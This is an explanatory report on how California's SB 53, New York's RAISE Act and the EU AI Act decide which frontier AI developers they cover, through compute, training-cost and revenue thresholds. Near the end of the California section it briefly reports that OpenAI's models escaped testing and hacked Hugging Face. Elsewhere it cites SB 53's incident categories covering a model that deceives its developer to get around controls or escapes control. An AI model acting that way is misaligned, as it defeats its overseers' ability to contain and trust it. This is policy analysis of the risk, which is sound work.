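# Revenue-based and compute-based thresholds in frontier AI safety law

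## What can a frontier AI law measure to decide whom it covers?

Frontier AI safety laws put duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Depending on the law, developers may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft, publish an account of how they manage its risks, or report serious incidents to a regulator. Legislators want to prevent large-scale harm from AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and models that escape human control. The main examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the chapter of the European Union's AI Act on general-purpose models. In the two states, the heaviest duties depend on both the computing used to develop a model and its developer's revenue, while in the EU they depend mainly on the computing.

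A frontier AI law needs a coverage test, a rule for deciding which developers it binds. "Frontier model" has no settled meaning outside the statutes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says that when a law leaves such a term vague, cautious companies pay to meet duties they may not have, others break the law without realising it, and courts face many disputes about scope. The usual remedy is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds it.

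Two of the report's examples from older law use thresholds that serve different purposes. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below a coverage threshold in federal labour law, which spares them some record-keeping that they would struggle to do. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra supervision from the Federal Reserve because their failure would hurt everybody else. Much of the argument about frontier AI thresholds comes from wanting one number to serve both purposes.

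### Tests of the model and tests of the company

A test of the model measures the computing used to train it, the cost of that computing, or what the finished model can do. A test of the company measures something about the developer, such as its annual revenue or its total spending on AI development. The two tests can give different results. For example, a revenue test could cover only one of two companies that trained identical models, and it could not distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one owned by the same company.

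Training cost describes how a single model was trained, but because it is measured in dollars, it also gives some indication of the developer's finances. *The California Report* groups cost with compute and adds a separate category for measures of impact, such as the number of users. The EU already regulates the largest online platforms this way, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users. A law can also measure a model's capability relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition stays current as models improve, but a developer has to know how its rivals are doing to tell whether it is covered. The same paper observes that compute, revenue and spending thresholds are more common in regulation.

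### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is a count, not a speed, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. News coverage often confuses the two. For example, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives the American threshold in operations "per second". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to calculate the total from a chip's speed. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of those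 chips running at full speed for a year.

Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a decent estimate. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training consists of feeding it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4. Hence the standard rule of thumb:

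training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of the 10^26 in the American state laws. The model is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California's. At the same size, it would need about 83 trillion training tokens to cross the American threshold.

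Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for these the formula should include only the active parameters. The estimate also covers only the main training run, called pre-training, and leaves out the later fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total in the figures they had in 2024. The EU counts the later stages too. The counting method can determine whether a law covers a model near the threshold, but it matters little for models far from it.

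### Where 10^26 came from

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats this as the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Companies planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government, describe how they were securing the model and hand over the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Both figures were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, which it was to update regularly. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, but the 10^26 figure remained in use.

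Officials justified the 10^26 threshold by the models it would cover. According to TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023), a Biden official told a briefing that it would not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation of leading ones. CIO Dive quotes a senior official saying that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market". The research group Epoch estimated that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of that compute. The figure marked the limit of people's experience, not a measured point at which danger began. *Legal Considerations* also explains it as a significant step into uncharted territory.

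Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, defended the same figure. In a letter that ABC News quotes, he argued that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the threshold exempted models known to be incapable of critical harm from the bill's testing duties. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected to compute thresholds in general, saying there was "no clear scientific support" for using them as a proxy for risk. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because 10^26 was a reasonable estimate in 2023 of where experience with models ended, but no experiment supported it as a permanent measure of danger. The range of models that developers have experience with also grows as training compute increases. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute doubles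 roughly every six months, a pace that closes a fivefold gap in about fourteen months.

### Two ways to miss, and what a good test needs

A legal test is over-inclusive if it covers developers who pose little of the risk that the law addresses, and under-inclusive if it misses developers who do pose it. Any fixed threshold will make some errors of both kinds because risk increases gradually. AI is unusually hard because a compute threshold can become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at the same time. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so capable models start to fall below the threshold. Chips also get cheaper, which allows firms with more ordinary budgets to train models above it.

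Whether a law joins two tests with "or" or "and" can greatly change whom it covers, as the drafts of SB 1047 show. In May 2024 the bill covered a model if it passed 10^26 operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final text required a model to pass 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* points out that the early version guarded against covering too few models and the final one against covering too many. The changes made little practical difference in 2024, but over a decade the two versions would have covered very different sets of developers.

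People who compare tests repeatedly mention five properties. The most obvious is that the measure should track risk. Compute does so indirectly, because more computing leads to fewer prediction errors, fewer errors to greater ability, and greater ability to greater potential for harm, but each step holds only loosely. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

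The measure should also be available before training starts, because some precautions are useless afterwards. For example, if a developer learns only from the finished model's test scores that it should have guarded the model against theft, the model may already have been stolen. Developers can estimate compute before training because they budget for it in advance. Capability can't be measured until there is a model to test, and user numbers aren't available until after release. Last year's revenue is known in time, but it may be a poor guide to next year's model.

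Outsiders should also be able to check the figure. *The California Report* cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies judge for themselves whether they were in scope, which risked nearly all of them deciding they were not. Compute can be checked in principle, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing what the customer is building. In practice, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. Revenue has an advantage here because accountants and tax authorities already examine it.

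Training cost is a less simple measure than it looks, because estimates of it vary. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, on the admittedly optimistic assumption that a developer can rent an Nvidia H100 chip for $1.80 an hour. *Legal Considerations* puts the same run above $100 million. If a law covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would cover this model under the second estimate but not the first.

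Last, someone must be able to change the test. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their theoretical operations per second. According to *Legal Considerations*, ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The unit of measurement itself then became outdated, which the paper says left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years. *The California Report* accordingly recommends that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metric as well as the number.

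No available measure has all five properties. A test of capability comes closest to measuring the danger directly, and the federal government now has one. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses benchmarks of models' ability to carry out cyber operations to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers who choose to take part can give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this kind of benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. That may be right, but the benchmarks are classified and, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, the White House does not plan to publish the framework around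 them, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold is. To handle trade-offs like this, Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an easy first filter, then studying the models above the threshold more closely to decide what their developers must do. *The California Report* is less favorable toward compute but reaches nearly the same conclusion.

### The ladder-pulling charge

Apart from whether these laws cover the dangerous models, many opponents worry that leading AI companies support safety rules because the costs keep smaller rivals from catching up. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports an October 2025 post in which David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting startups. The charge can hold even if no one is lying about the danger, and it is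 stronger in that case. The R Street Institute draws on an old idea in economics, the alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which an industry and a sincere moral campaign want the same regulation for different reasons. The companies may believe everything they say about risk and still benefit, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a safety programme costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company taking in $10 billion and 20% for one taking in $10 million. The large company probably runs such a programme already, so a law requiring one costs it almost nothing, while a newcomer has to build the programme before it has a product to sell. The leaders did their own catching up before any of these rules existed. On this view, sincere arguments for safety make matters worse, because they give legislators a respectable reason to enact a barrier that they would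 refuse if an incumbent simply asked for one.

A revenue test directly exempts the developers who can least afford to comply, but a developer with little revenue can still build risky models. *The California Report* advises against generic company-level thresholds for this reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer whose models are influential and potentially risky. It adds that the same thresholds can cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Yet it also accepts that an exemption by revenue or headcount may be right where the purpose is to encourage startups. If a legislature wants both to encourage startups and to cover risky developers, such an exemption can help with the first aim but undermine the second.

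A compute threshold depends on the model and not on who made it, so a young company with one very large training run and no income gets the same duties as Google. Heim and Koessler think this problem is mild because anyone who can pay for that much computing is well funded. That was mostly true in 2024, but it becomes less true each year. They cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of their $70 million run to around $35 million in 2026 and below $20 million by the end of the decade. A startup may also have raised enough money for one training run but have little left for lawyers. Requiring both high compute and high revenue, as California and New York now do for their heaviest duties, protects that startup but also exempts its model from those duties, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

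## Why did California choose a $500 million revenue test?

SB 1047, California's first attempt at frontier safety legislation, applied to developers based only on their models, and so did the first full draft of SB 53, the successor that became law. Legislators added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to spare startups. By September they had raised it to $500 million, while they were trimming the bill to reduce opposition. They explained why they wanted a revenue test, but not why they set it at $500 million.

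### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have asked far more of their developers than SB 53 does. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 (2025), developers would have had to secure a model and build in a way to shut it down before training it, judge whether it could cause critical harm before releasing it, and hire outside auditors. If a model did harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost just over $100 million to train, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

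The cost test already gave small companies some protection, since few could spend $100 million on a single training run. But it did not protect a company that had raised and spent that much but had no revenue yet.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the committee reprints, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

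Nothing in the message suggests measuring a developer's revenue. Addressing a worry about small but dangerous models would mean extending the law to them, and addressing a worry about red tape on harmless uses would mean looking at how people use a model. A revenue test does neither. Because SB 53 adds it to a compute threshold, the test can only take developers out of the heavier tier, not bring in a small developer whose model falls below 10^26 operations.

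### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. The group's general advice was to pick the measure that matches the law's purpose, then check how early a developer can know the figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it.

The working group called generic developer-level thresholds, such as those based on headcount or revenue, "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". It objected mainly that they miss small developers like DeepSeek and catch very large companies from other industries. It added that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by some conventional measures, such as headcount. The group was warning about "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, which leaves some room for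 a measure designed with AI companies in mind.

The group's support for training compute is easy to overstate. It did write that compute "may still be the most attractive option", but only among measures of cost, because dataset size and money spent are harder to compare between developers. It also advised against using compute alone, for these reasons:

- Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute.
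- Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so legislators may have to update the number very often.
- Compute gives little indication of how widely a model will spread, which affects how much harm it can do.
- Developers increasingly spend compute when a model answers questions, after training has ended.
- Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, and large-scale synthetic data make the compute behind a model hard to count.

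A draft of the report drew more than 60 public responses. Respondents who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to use them, but all accepted that compute has significant flaws. The group sharpened its criticism of compute in the final version. For safety laws, it saw more promise in testing models for dangerous abilities and in evidence of their effects after release, though it saw practical problems with both.

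SB 53 departs from this advice less than it might seem, because the revenue test applies only to developers who have already passed the compute threshold. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no obligations under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model. This mostly resolves the worry about large companies from other industries, but not the worry about small developers with risky models, such as DeepSeek.

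### From $100 million to $500 million

SB 53 began as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of July 9, 2025, Scott Wiener announced that the bill would also require the largest AI companies to disclose how they handle safety. The draft at that stage used only compute to define a "large developer", which meant anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.

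The drafters evidently thought the compute threshold was enough to spare small companies. They included a finding that it "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same argument to the committee, writing that the bill would put no burden on smaller companies. If they were right, a revenue test would have made no difference in 2025. It would have protected small companies only in later years, when cheaper chips might bring 10^26 operations within a startup's budget.

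At the committee's July 16 hearing, Wiener's bill gained a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The amended draft also appears to strike the finding about highly resourced developers. In its July analysis, the committee described the new condition as a response to the working group's criticism of compute, and as a way to make sure that the law reaches only major developers and does not overburden startups. Only the point about startups is a good reason for it. The working group had criticized compute as a poor guide to risk, and adding a revenue test does not make it a better one. But the group had also said that a revenue-based exemption may be appropriate if legislators want to encourage startups, as the committee did.

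The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, which had used it nine days earlier when describing its own proposal for transparency rules. In a later letter to the committee supporting the bill, reprinted in the committee's September analysis, Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies, saying they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. The first reason can't justify the revenue test, because the compute threshold already excludes companies that have not trained a powerful model. The revenue test matters only for a company that has trained one and earns little, and the case for exempting that company depends entirely on what it can afford.

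Legislators could have gone back to SB 1047's training-cost test instead. But the working group had said that spending is hard to compare between developers, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had warned against using training cost as a fallback. That may be why the committee turned to revenue, although the committee did not discuss the choice in its analysis. One critic, the tech industry association Chamber of Progress, attacked SB 53 for a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

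The Chamber of Commerce coalition also objected to the bill's focus on large developers. It wanted the bill to target "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek to show that small companies can build risky models.

By September 5 the revenue threshold was $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists the increase among about a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed the independent audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry.

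The committee gives no calculation for the $500 million figure. It does not estimate compliance costs or count the companies between the old threshold and the new one. The number looks like the result of bargaining, but it is unclear whom it was meant to satisfy. In September, the Chamber of Commerce coalition was still complaining that the bill left out smaller developers with dangerous models, and a higher revenue threshold leaves out more of them.

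The September amendments narrowed the bill and also split it into two tiers. Under the July amendments, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties, however much compute it had used. In the September version, every developer of a frontier model has some basic duties. The Chamber of Commerce coalition missed this when it wrote that the bill covered frontier models "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. The table shows how each version treats the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

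| Developer's annual revenue | Draft of July 8 | After the July 16 amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | Full duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $100 million to $500 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Over $500 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The September changes helped the companies in the middle row most and ended the brief, complete exemption for those in the top row. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

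### What each tier owes

The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that most of SB 53's obligations apply only to large frontier developers. The table lists the duties as described in the committee's September analysis.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish a short report with its website, a way to get in touch, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played |
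| Safety planning | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Using models internally | No duty | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
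| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | Make none about whether it follows its own framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to those who use it |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |

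The law's central requirement is the framework, in which a large developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model from theft and how it would respond to an incident. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

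SB 53 requires developers above the revenue threshold to explain in a framework whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework, but it sets no standard for how good the framework has to be. Anthropic wrote that these requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already do, so the extra cost for them is probably small. A company with no safety team would find compliance harder, because it would have to create the practices before it could describe them.

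The lower tier requires much less disclosure than the word "transparency" suggests. A smaller frontier developer has to state which languages its model supports, but it doesn't have to assess whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, or disclose the result if it does. Its incident reports would also tend to come late, because three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened: death or injury from theft or tampering, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which can serve as an early warning, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

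Only large frontier developers face penalties, which apply if they fail to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework. A smaller developer that hides an incident also breaks the law, but the state can't fine it under SB 53's penalty clause. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just passes the revenue test. The Chamber of Commerce coalition still thought this excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days in which companies could correct mistakes.

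### How California counts compute and revenue

Under the definitions now in force, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a developer counts the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes it makes to the model. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

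A frontier developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. In ordinary legal usage, affiliates are companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies with the same controlling owner. The July draft counted only the developer's own revenue, so a rich company could have avoided the law by putting its AI lab into a subsidiary with almost no sales. Under the enacted wording, a lab with $20 million in revenue is large if its parent company takes in $2 billion. An outside investor, even one that has put billions into the lab, would not normally count as an affiliate unless it controls the lab.

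Gross revenue is a company's total sales from all lines of business, before subtracting costs. It can overstate or understate what a developer can afford. A company that takes in $600 million and loses $5 billion counts as large because profit doesn't matter. Money from investors is not revenue, so a startup that raises $3 billion and sells $30 million worth of services does not count as large, even though it could easily pay for a compliance team.

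Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer can tell on January 1 which tier it will be in for the next twelve months. But this also delays the move to the higher tier for a developer whose revenue is growing. Suppose a developer whose affiliates earn nothing has revenue of $200 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. It stays in the lower tier throughout 2027, even if its sales for the year pass $500 million in March, and moves up only on January 1, 2028. If it releases a new frontier model in November 2027, it doesn't have to publish a risk assessment with it. The delay benefits the fastest-growing companies, which in AI are often the ones whose models have just become much better.

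The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, credits the two simple thresholds with giving the law a clear and narrow scope, though it thinks the definition of "frontier" could be better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the thresholds are meant to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. Those aims conflict when a smaller company builds one of the most capable systems, and in that case the law mostly spares the company.

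### Who can change the definitions

Legislators knew that this gap might come to matter. The July draft of SB 53 included a finding that, in future, models from "smaller companies or that are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk", and that new legislation may then be necessary. The draft would also have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, though only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. An Attorney General who found that poorer or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk would have had to send the Legislature a proposal for dealing with it.

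The September amendments replaced this power with an annual review by the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the text. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must tell the Legislature if the law's three main definitions need changing, and in what way. They are the definitions of a frontier model, of its developer and of a large developer. The department has to take five things into account:

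- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with an instruction to follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can check the answer

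The last three closely follow the practical tests in *The California Report*. None of the five concerns how well a definition tracks danger. The department could still raise the subject, since it must assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but the instructions steer it away from questioning the revenue test on those grounds. The statute directs it to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". That phrase is the clearest evidence of the revenue test's purpose, which was to place the heavier duties on developers who could afford them. The department is supposed to recommend a different number or measure if $500 million in revenue stops identifying those developers. The section has no equivalent of the Attorney General's duty to propose a plan for risky developers with fewer resources.

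The department accepted comments on the three definitions through an online form until June 1, 2026. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026. The definitions will stay the same until the Legislature passes a bill to change them, whatever the department recommends.

Pressure to revisit the law has since grown. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the company's own models escaped testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, listed which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk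 for years. It also notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a change to California's definitions could leave the states with different rules about which developers they cover.

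## Why did New York drop its training-cost trigger?

New York's training-cost trigger never had any practical effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite it. The original was nominally in force for eight days, from March 19, 2026, until Hochul signed the rewrite on March 27. The rewrite replaced the trigger with California's compute threshold and revenue test and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. New York probably dropped the trigger because Hochul wanted the state's law to match California's. Nobody involved seems to have argued publicly that revenue is the better measure.

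### What the December 2025 act covered

The text that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put duties only on a "large developer". A company became one if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A model counted as a frontier model if it met either of these descriptions:

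- It took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the computing cost more than $100 million.
- Its developer distilled it from a model that had passed both of those marks, and the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

The $100 million total mattered only to a company whose frontier models were all distilled, since anyone who had trained a $100 million model had already spent that much. A company with one $6 million distilled model fell below the total and had no duties. It would have needed 17 such models before the act applied.

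Law firms did not all read the act this way. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Burgher Gray warned that a startup with $30 million in capital would face the full set of duties after spending $5 million on distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), listed the $5 million figure beside the $100 million total as one of several criteria. In *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, Cooley described a test of spending more than $5 million on a single model, which had been in earlier drafts but was not in the signed text. The signed text fairly clearly exempts the startup in Burgher Gray's example. But if specialist lawyers could misjudge who was covered, a small company without such lawyers might have made the same mistake.

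### Turning operations into dollars

To apply a cost trigger, someone has to convert computing into money:

cost = operations ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

Suppose a chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. It then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The run costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and $69 million at $1, and it passes the $100 million threshold only if the price is above about $1.44.

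Those two prices are assumptions, not current market quotes. Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of $1.80 an hour lies between them and would put this run at $125 million. But they estimated about $70 million for 10^26 operations, which implies that each chip averages roughly 7 × 10^14 operations a second. Two developers could therefore pay the same hourly price and train models of the same size, yet the act would have covered only the one that used its chips less efficiently.

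Developers' computing costs also vary with how they get their chips. One may own them, another may rent them at a discount on a long contract, and a third may get them from an investor as part of a larger deal. The act priced all computing at the average published rate for cloud computing in the United States when training began, so private discounts and price changes during training did not affect the calculated cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, called this definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

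That is a fair point about using public prices, but the act did not specify which chips to include in the average, or whether to use hourly rates or the cheaper rates for long contracts. It left the calculation to the developer, "as reasonably assessed". For a training run near the threshold, a reasonable choice between two published prices could have decided whether the developer had any duties under the act.

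A fixed cost threshold would also eventually exempt larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper. At the 2.1-year doubling rate that Heim and Koessler cite, a run at the compute threshold that costs $139 million now will cost $100 million in about a year. After that, the cost condition would decide coverage. Another 4.2 years later, $100 million would pay for 4 × 10^26 operations, four times the compute threshold. This is a weakness for safety because the exempt models would become more capable, though some people would count it as an advantage that the law would keep applying only to developers that spend heavily. The signed act had no procedure for updating the figure.

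### Failed runs, experiments and teacher models

In the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, introduced in March 2025, "compute cost" meant the cost of the computing used to train a model. The signed version counted only "the final training run". Suppose a developer spends $30 million on experiments, $60 million on an abandoned run and $90 million on the run that produces its model. It has spent $180 million on computing, but the act counts only $90 million, so the model is exempt.

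In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue instead for counting everything a developer spends on computing and other technical work for a model, including abandoned versions and any larger "teacher" model it trains for distillation. They argue that narrower counting gives developers a reason to move work into whatever is exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, a figure that left out the cost of its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. They make the same criticism of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose guidelines would leave out discarded versions, as New York's final wording did.

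Counting everything also creates problems. A company's research usually feeds into several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity about which work belongs to which model is inevitable. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety testing cannot push a developer over the threshold, but somebody has to decide which work qualifies. To address these problems, they would require developers to produce itemised accounts that an outsider can audit.

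The first print of New York's bill required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year, and it set maximum fines at 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The reports would have given the state a number to check, but the fines would have given developers another reason to keep that number low. The State Senate's next print dropped the annual report and replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. As signed, the act's coverage depended on a cost figure that developers calculated themselves and did not have to file with anyone.

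The phrase "final training run" was unclear because it might or might not include the stages after pre-training. If pre-training costs $95 million and the later stages cost $40 million, the model exceeds the cost threshold only if the phrase covers both. The amended law avoids this question by expressly counting the later stages, as California's law does.

### Whom each version covers

The March 2026 amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article. It defines a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer almost exactly as California does, and has the same split between basic and full duties. The table compares the original and amended versions for hypothetical developers whose only models are those listed. The training run in the table is the one from the example above, which used just over 10^26 operations.

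| Developer's annual revenue | Its models | Act signed in December 2025 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | One run costing $139 million | Full duties | Full duties |
| $30 million | One run costing $139 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| $5 billion | One run costing $69 million | No duties | Full duties |
| $30 million | One run costing $69 million | No duties | Basic duties |
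| Any | One distilled model costing $6 million | No duties | No duties |
| $5 billion | One run costing $139 million, and a $6 million model distilled from it | Full duties for both models | Full duties for the larger model only |

At $2 an hour, $6 million buys about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 4% of the compute threshold. The amended law has no separate rule for distilled models, and its definition does not add the teacher's compute to the student's. A distilled model that costs $6 million to train is therefore not a frontier model, whoever makes it.

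The last two rows show that the distillation clause mainly covered the smaller, cheaper versions that leading companies make of their own best models, but not a newcomer whose only product was a distilled copy of someone else's model.

According to Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, supporters of the training-cost trigger meant it to keep companies like China's DeepSeek subject to New York's rules. When Hochul proposed removing it, one of Lapowsky's sources said, "They just let China off the hook." The concern was real. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had reported DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms using over 24,000 accounts for what it judged to be attempts at distillation. But given the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek would have needed to spend much more on frontier models to reach $100 million, so the trigger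 would probably not have covered it unless its other models made up the difference.

The clause would also have been hard to enforce against anyone who distilled a competitor's model. It applied only if the competitor's model had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that queries a rival's closed model usually cannot know either figure, and the rival has little reason to publish them.

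### Why the text changed

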